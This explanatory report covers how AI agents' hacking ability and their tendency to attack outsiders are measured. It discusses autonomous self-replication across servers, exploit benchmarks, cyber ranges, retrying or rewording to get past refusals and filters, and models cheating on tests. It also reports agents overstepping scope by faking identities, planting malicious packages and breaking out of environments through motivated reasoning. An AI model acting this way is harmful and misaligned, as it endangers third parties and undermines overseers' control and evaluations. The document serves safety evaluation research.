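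AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four capabilities. The agent must obtain its model's weights, the large files of numbers that determine how the model behaves. It must also obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without people regaining control. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts at a selection of tasks testing these capabilities, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. AISI still thought at that point that agents were unlikely to succeed in the real world, because they would have to complete the steps in sequence without being detected.

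In May 2026, a team at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested hacking and self-copying together (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, running on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, copied its weights, harness and instructions there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to a machine in India. Each target had a different security flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

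In repeated tests of a single step, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in a third of the runs where it did not refuse the task. The Claude models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

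The targets were very easy. Each was a website the researchers had built with one simple flaw and no defences, and it stored the login details for its own server, which real sites rarely do. The prompt told the agent where to find its target. Every target also needed a powerful graphics processor to run the copy, and only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have one.

A population of agents grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other copy before someone stops it. If a copy tries n suitable servers and has a chance p of succeeding at each, it makes n × p copies on average. A larger Qwen model succeeded about 6% of the time at the third step of a chain, so each copy would have to try about 16 suitable servers. With Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three, each copy would have to try four.

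If each attempt took an hour, even 16 attempts would fit into a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so time would probably not be the main constraint. The researchers expect the hardest part to be finding enough servers that are reachable, vulnerable and sufficiently powerful, but they did not test this. Refusals would also slow the spread, because a copy that refuses to attack produces no further copies. The larger Qwen model refused in 62% of its first-step runs, but rewording the task could often get around this.

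An agent could rent computing power instead of stealing it. Air and colleagues put the price of a suitable processor for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 every day to cover its rent. The agent would also need a way to receive and spend money, which could subject it to identity checks. So far there is more evidence that agents can spend money than that they can earn it reliably.

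To copy themselves, the most capable closed models would also have to get their own weights out of their developers' systems. They could instead install a downloadable model, as Claude did in Palisade's tests, but that model would be less capable. The difference may not stay large for long. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

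An agent's propensity to copy itself without instructions seems to depend heavily on the situation. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic business settings and found that the risk was widespread but varied greatly with the circumstances. A criminal who deliberately released a self-copying agent would not need it to have this propensity, and could choose a downloadable model and pay for the first server. The outside experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals than about agents that spread on their own, though mainly because criminals can use agents to automate hacking methods that already work.

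## How attack capability is measured

Copying a model to a poorly protected server and taking over AISI's simulated company network both require hacking, but the second is far harder, so their success rates are not comparable. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know what the agent was given at the start, what counted as success, how long it had, and how many attempts it was allowed.

### Questions and single tasks

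The simplest test is a set of hundreds of questions about computer security. A tester gives the model only the text of each question and automatically checks its answers against the expected ones. This technique is common, and AISI has used it for quick assessments. It takes little effort, but it doesn't test whether a model can use the information to carry out an attack. A model may correctly explain how a type of attack works and then fail to detect that its own attack program has crashed. A low score is not very reassuring either, because an agent with web access can look up missing information.

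In a capture-the-flag task, the agent receives a target system, a short description and some tools. AISI has 96 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. The tasks cover skills such as breaking weak encryption and taking apart a finished program to see how it works.

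Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. Progress was just as fast on Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from hacking contests. The hardest task took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. AI World puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at about 17% and Mythos Preview's at 100% on the first attempt.

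Capture-the-flag scores leave out most of an attack. The test's designers have already chosen the target, put a flaw in it and made sure that exploiting the flaw leads to the flag, a hidden piece of text that the agent must find. The agent gets no credit for partial progress and no penalty for activity that a defender would easily detect.

### Benchmarks of real flaws

CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 flaws from real open-source programs. The agent receives a program's code and a description of the flaw, and it succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw. This usually crashes the program, which is much less than breaking into a system.

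*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym ends, giving the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. The agent must then write an exploit that runs its own code with rights it should not have. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system) and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

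Capturing the flag is not enough to succeed. A second AI system reads the record of the run and checks that the agent used the flaw it was given. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human reviewers on 58 runs. One agreed with the reviewers every time and the other 56 times. (This is the kind of judge that the agents in OpenAI's July test expected when they attacked Hugging Face.)

The results below come from one attempt at each task, lasting up to two hours. For the last column, the researchers repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, such as storing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses.

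| Model | Flags captured | Given flaw exploited | Also exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The defences stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits, so old protections still help a lot. But 45 working exploits against protected software would be very valuable to a criminal. The score doesn't include how the attacker found the flaw or any partial progress.

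ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, does give partial credit. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8 and records how far the agent gets, from causing a crash to running any code it likes. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 32%, although it never reached the last stage. The strongest models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. (CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models.)

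By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the agent received the flaw, the patch that fixes it, debugging tools and five attempts. The result therefore does not show that Astra could break into any browser it comes across. Anthropic also uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Its Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both, and on nearly all the other hacking tests Anthropic reported.

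PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, tests models on known security flaws in four settings: alone, among machines without flaws, in chains, and behind defensive software. None of the seven models in the original study got past the defences, but all were older than Mythos Preview.

### A simulated company network

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine such skills. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside a company's network, which has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The agent first finds out which machines it can reach and what they run. It then exploits a chain of weaknesses, each giving it access to the next, until it controls the whole network. Success means completing all 32 steps, but AISI also records how far each attempt gets within a limit of 100 million tokens.

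| Model | Average steps completed | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (downloadable) | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (downloadable) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest US models, as of July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 |

GPT-5.5, released soon after Mythos Preview, took over the network in three out of ten attempts. By July, UK AISI and CAISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had done so at least once.

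An average can hide large differences between attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its first ten attempts, but three of them reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cannot tell from a curve of steps against tokens whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long operation.

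Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the company's own test of multi-step attacks. Models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. But because those tests miss such failures, they would, if anything, overestimate what a model can do.

Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The steps must be harder or longer, since models completed The Last Ones first. No other model had completed Cooling Tower when the later version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

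### Searches of real software

The most realistic test is to have an agent look for unknown flaws in software that people use. An expert gives the agent a program and some tools, then checks whatever it reports. Success means a confirmed flaw or, better, a working exploit. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview this way because no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for it at the time. The model's reported finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

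Finding a previously unknown flaw is strong evidence of an agent's ability, because nobody can have published the solution. These discoveries are hard to turn into a score, though, because the number of flaws found depends on how many programs the agent searched, how much the tester spent and how much experts helped. Once the software's maker has fixed a flaw, other testers cannot fairly repeat the search.

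People also do much of the work in some of these exercises. AISI's engineers and security staff spent two weeks using several models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, but the exercise measured what the staff could do with AI, and an agent alone might have found fewer.

Irregular built FrontierCyber to make such tests more systematic. It has 226 challenges on real systems, sorted by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of this kind are most relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, because its definition refers to zero-day exploits against hardened real systems.

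### Getting the model's full ability

Testers usually switch off cyber classifiers before they measure ability. Wang and colleagues found that with OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 exploited none of the flaws in ExploitGym, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. Without the filters, it exploited 120. Testing with the filters on measures how well they work, while testing without them shows what an attacker could do after getting around them.

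A model can still refuse a task because of its safety training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times in ExploitGym, which lowered its score. These refusals may not stop a persistent attacker. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

A token budget limits how much work a model can do on a task, like the time limit in an exam. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5 percentage points, and the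 next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

Attackers can afford runs of this size. AISI's average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so five runs of all 96 tasks would cost around $4,800. A full run of The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far.

AISI and Irregular recommend looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283. The cost per success is very high when the token budget is tiny, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that can no longer succeed.

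Results also depend on how a tester divides the token budget. A budget of 100 million tokens allows one long attempt or forty attempts of 2.5 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, so the forty short attempts would probably all have failed. Time limits have a similar effect. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting new flaws well after the normal limit of two hours.

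Long attempts require a suitable harness. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's harness replaces older parts of the record with a summary. Specialised tools might raise scores further, but Wang and colleagues did not give their agents any for analysing flaws. Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to test clients' defences, went further than most testers. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes its co-founder David Slater as saying that, with extra training and human expertise, its agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. A well-funded attacker could presumably do the same, so a score from a simple harness probably underestimates what such an attacker could achieve.

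Feedback also raises models' scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit answers repeatedly on a test of very hard academic questions. This raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. In AISI's hacking tests, the agent learns whether it has succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can usually see whether a password works.

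### One attempt or ten

The earlier formula for the chance of a harmful act in many runs also applies to repeated attack attempts, if the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 60% | 99.99% |

The left-hand column applies to an attacker whom the victim would lock out after the first failure, and the right-hand column applies to a criminal who tries ten similar firms and needs to get into only one. A developer could therefore report a success rate of either 10% or 65% for the same model, and both would be correct.

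Two models with the same average score can also differ in how many tasks they solve when given repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 50% chance at each of ten tasks, while another always solves five of them and never solves the rest. Both average 50% with a single attempt per task. With ten attempts at each task, the first model will almost certainly solve all ten and the second will still solve five. McFadyen and colleagues therefore measure "reach" and "reliability" separately. A task is within a model's reach if the model succeeds in at least two of five attempts, and reliability is how often it succeeds at tasks within its reach. Newer models improved on both measures in AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, especially on the harder ones.

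Ten attempts are also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% after three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% after six. Mythos Preview's improvement from three takeovers to six on The Last Ones could therefore be partly luck. However, the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

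### How fast the ability is growing

A score of 73% on one test and 17 steps on another cannot go on the same graph. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given probability. The calculation uses the S-shaped curve from educational testing again. In a simple form,

P = σ(a(ln h − ln t)),

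where t is the time the expert needs, h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and a is the steepness of the curve. For a success rate of 80%, this gives

t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/a).

For example, if a is 1, a model that succeeds at one-hour tasks half the time succeeds at 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate, finding that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, though in May AISI could not tell whether growth had sped up permanently. AISI also cites METR's results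 for software tasks, which show a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months.

These estimates are least reliable for the best models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model hardly ever fails, the fitted curve gives little idea of how long tasks would have to be before it started failing. The human times are uncertain too, since AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

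The token budget affects both the horizon and how fast it appears to grow. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so the growth trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. That difference would shorten an eight-month doubling time to five months.

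### Errors that make a score too high

Ranges without defenders exaggerate the danger to any company that watches its network. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would end the attack. The chance of completing all of them unnoticed would be

0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

so a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. The real effect might be smaller, since a careful agent could avoid the noisier methods. AISI plans to add monitoring and active responses to its ranges, and Sperisen and colleagues at RAND call for active defenders too. Sperisen and colleagues warn, however, that such tests cost more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

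The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a real company because its designers made sure that a complete route through it exists. ExploitGym, by contrast, uses real flaws, and its makers do not know whether all of them are exploitable. Together, the models they tested, some with longer time limits, exploited only 239 of the 898 flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157, which is 17% of the whole set but 66% of the 239 that at least one model exploited.

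A model may also score well because it already knows the answer or finds it online. Public benchmarks mostly use old flaws, which the model may have read about in training. According to Socket, OpenAI warns that this may have inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench. An agent with internet access can search for someone else's solution during a test. In either case, the score would overstate how well the model can exploit flaws that nobody has written about, but it would more accurately reflect how well it can attack firms that have not fixed well-known flaws.

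### Shortcuts

Looking up the solution is one of several shortcuts AISI counts as cheating. Others include attacking the machine that runs the test and probing the scoring software in case it leaks the flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not cheat more often.

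When a model cheats successfully on a test, its score is usually too high. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and to their knowledge cheating has not inflated any published score. They can't rely on asking the model, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. METR has had more trouble with cheating, which AISI reports significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

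But disqualifying every unintended solution can make a score understate the danger an agent poses. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the vulnerability it was given. Typically, the agent had found a more useful one nearby. Wang and colleagues were right to exclude these cases from a measure of how well agents exploit a particular vulnerability. But a company under attack would not care which vulnerability the agent used, so the total of 210 flags is arguably the better measure of danger. This reasoning would not apply to a flag stolen from the scoring software, because the victim of a real attack has no such software.

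### Errors that make a score too low

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything on it, so it can no longer measure improvement. Slater told Axios that Armadin had considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A comparison based only on the easier tests would have missed much of that lead.

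Testing an early version can also understate a model's capability. Anyone who relied on the first Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower would have underestimated the later version, which had the same name.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would need to recognise the test and have some reason to appear less capable. Recognising the test may not be difficult. AISI placed an OpenClaw agent in an isolated environment, and despite the precautions the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a model's awareness of being tested as a limit of its alignment tests, and discusses cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded. None of this shows that a model has deliberately failed a hacking task.

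Deliberate failure would be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6 because it often decided that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped early. Poor judgement or a lack of persistence could explain this, and Wang and colleagues do not suggest that the model failed on purpose. A tester could investigate by making the agent continue or giving it part of the solution. If a small hint led to a very large improvement, the original score probably underestimated the agent's capability, whatever the reason.

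## How the tendency to attack outsiders is measured

In a capability test, the tester gives the agent a target, such as a flaw, a machine or a network, and scores how far the agent gets with it. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the agent would attack an outsider that nobody had mentioned. A more capable model can also be less likely to attack outsiders. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of nine models it compared in September 2026. In a test that AISI reported in October, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for the older Mythos 5.

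In a propensity test, the tester must tempt the agent by setting a task that is very hard or impossible to complete as intended and putting a useful-looking outside target within reach, without telling the agent to attack it. The attack must also be within the agent's abilities, because otherwise a lack of skill would look like restraint. When Anthropic built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, it kept the flaws easy to exploit so that the result would depend on the agent's willingness to attack. Testers cannot use a real outsider as the target, so a second language model usually simulates the outside world by writing the results that the agent's commands would have produced.

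Testers can replay a recording of a real incident, write new scenarios, or restart ordinary jobs from a developer's logs. A replay stays close to what happened but covers only one situation. Written scenarios can cover many situations, but the agent may detect that they are artificial.

### Resampling a recorded run

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same record can lead to different next steps. In resampling, researchers choose a point in the record, for example just before the agent decided to publish a malicious package, and delete everything after it. They make many copies, leave some unchanged and alter one piece of evidence in the rest. The model then continues every copy for one or more turns. A grader, usually another model, classifies what the agent did, and the researchers count the results.

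If the agent attacks in 45 of 100 unchanged copies and in 5 of 100 altered ones, the altered evidence lowers the rate by 40 percentage points. If it attacks in 45 of each, the evidence made no difference to its behaviour, whatever the agent wrote about it. The comparison is more reliable than either rate alone, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually misjudge both sets of copies in the same way.

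Anthropic took the run in which Mythos 5 published its package and restarted it from two points. In some copies, it made it clearer that the systems were real, for instance by adding details of genuine security certificates. Among copies restarted from the later point, just before the model committed to its plan, this raised the share in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. In one copy, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

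When the researchers added a blunter line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went on to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of copies it searched for a simulated way to do so. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope made the model stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since then, compared with 0% without a reminder.

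Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, changed its behaviour a lot when it saw signs that it lacked permission. More proof that its target was a real company had almost no effect, because it had already recognised this.

| Evidence added to the Opus 4.7 run | Any contact with the real site | Scans, changes or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
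| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

When asked whether it was authorised to enter the company's system, the model answered 75% of the time that it was. The researchers then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live service, and the model answered every time that it did not cover one. Without such questions, the model brought up permission in only 1.5% of the replays.

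The internal research model had ended its own attack after recognising a real company, which seemed to be the most reassuring moment in the four incidents. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten turns offered the same independent chance, it would take about 120 turns before the model was more likely than not to have stopped:

1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49.

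However, the chances may not be independent. Some runs might stop soon and others never, and Anthropic could not tell which pattern was more likely. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one lowered the rate of stopping to zero, so evidence that the victim was real did affect the model's behavior. When the researchers wrote into the model's reasoning that the company was real, the model stopped every time.

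Other models can also continue a recording. Claude Opus 5 never went ahead with the package plan but almost always went ahead with the attack that the research model had been about to make on neighbouring machines. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75 to 85% of attempts at the decision points in all three recordings. These results cover a single turn following another model's decisions, so they are weak evidence about what either model would do in a run of its own. Even a replay with the original model has this problem to some extent, because the agent starts with a plan already under way.

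### AISI's replays of its own incident

AISI used a similar method on the most serious run from its July incident, in which Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code into a stranger's project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the harness's summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet or stopped it and asked it about the maintainer.

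After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. With so few runs, the true chance that it would stop could be above zero, but it is unlikely to be higher than about 11%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. An instruction from the user might have worked better than one in a summary of the agent's earlier work.

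Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

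A model that says an attack is wrong when asked directly may still carry it out without recognising the harm, because the question raises an issue it might not otherwise consider. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. This is not much better for outsiders, since a question that makes an agent recognise harm helps only if someone asks it.

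The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of notes for Anthropic's coding agent, which supposedly marked it as bait, but many real programmers keep such a file. Another was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Some arguments were circular, such as that the test must have a solution and attacking the maintainer was the only route left, so the maintainer must be part of the test.

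Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All of the arguments supported carrying on, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as evidence of "motivated reasoning". That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so a model that reached the right answer had little need for bad arguments when good ones were available.

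### New scenarios

To compare models more broadly, testers need to let each model start its own run. Anthropic wrote capture-the-flag scenarios that the agent could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, on a simulated internet. It counted the runs in which the agent did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI built 100 scenarios. Each named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attacks on it. AISI recorded how far the agent went, from looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

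| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's scenarios | Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |

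Mythos 5 has by far the worst rate in both tests. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ so much between the tests that neither figure can be a general rate for these models. Anthropic counted more kinds of action than the other test did, and the model that ran its scenarios tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often real users give agents an impossible task with unclear limits.

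A low attack rate can have different causes. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack in AISI's scenarios, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and both newer OpenAI models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's 0% rate may therefore partly reflect limited skill, and a more capable model with the same inclinations could attack more often. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate may understate its tendency to attack.

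AISI first developed this test to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 simulated runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. Its actions included creating fake identities and making honest contributions to a project to build trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

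UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra considered scope in every run of a subset that AISI examined, and it often asked the user for permission. But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even in some cases where it had recognised them as automated.

Later figures for Astra are higher than the 12% in the system card. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) takes its 29.2% figure from AISI's report at the end of September, and the October investigation gives 32%. It is unclear why the figures differ, so comparing models within one version of the test is safer than comparing them across versions.

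Astra did much better in OpenAI's own tests. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the flag in the software around the test, where an agent could reach it by attacking something it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to get it that way in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs. In a different test, Sol followed improper instructions left by other agents on a message board 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

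No single result here should be treated as Astra's true propensity. A model that does not attack a test's own software may still attack a stranger's software project if that looks like a way to solve the task. OpenAI did not build training exercises to match its hidden-flag test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and stealing a flag from the test's own software is close to ordinary cheating. AISI's scenarios may have been less familiar to Astra.

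### Ordinary work

To estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary programming, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each generate a new one with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data or getting around a security control without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs (about 1 in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about 1 in 1,600).

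The tasks are far more typical than an impossible hacking challenge, but they come from one company's programmers and mainly show what an agent might do to its own user's systems. Many tasks may also have offered no useful outside target, so the low rates are weaker evidence about attacks on outsiders than they appear.

Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt its view that the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The tests simulated software and data-engineering jobs that an agent could complete only by breaking out of its assigned environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results suggest that impossible tasks are a bigger part of the problem than instructions to hack.

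### Why the agents went out of scope

The simplest explanation for what Mythos 5 did is that it believed it was in a simulation. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, it constantly described its surroundings as simulated, and it gave up its original route when told flatly that its surroundings were not simulated. In Anthropic's new scenarios, no model did anything severely harmful while stating that both the systems and the people were real. But this explanation does not show why Mythos 5 held that belief, and it cannot explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real.

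Anthropic tested whether the belief followed from the evidence by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run without the surrounding record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. For the research model, the figures were 66% without the record and 31% during the part of the run when it was deliberately checking whether its surroundings were real.

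Some of this gap is reasonable. A copy that sees one result by itself does not know that a tester has ruled out internet access, and an agent that does know this should start out sceptical. But enough evidence should overcome the doubt. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 19 to 1, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, the odds are

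19 ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 0.59,

and the agent should be only 37% sure. Real signs are not fully independent, because a very good replica would produce many of them at once. Still, Mythos 5 moved in the wrong direction. Around the time it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers to questions from researchers admitted that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although it had seen much more evidence by then.

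Biased reasoning therefore probably contributed. Recklessness is a separate fault, because an agent can doubt that its target is real and still decline to take the risk. Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to find out where it was. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in 7% of cases and took back the admission in 56%. Opus 4.7 was also reckless, but with much less bias. It got the facts right but did not ask about permission.

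The design of the tasks also mattered. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept it running. A working way to quit might have prevented both incidents. It might not have helped with Mythos 5, because the model's package plan might have been the intended solution if the registry had been simulated.

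Clear limits on scope would probably have prevented more attacks. The best evidence is Astra's test, where attacks fell from 60 to 2. Mythos 5 also usually obeyed a reminder it had just read. But the effect fades over a long run, and in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent still went outside its list of permitted targets. An outsider's safety also shouldn't depend on whether an operator remembered to forbid attacks on strangers.

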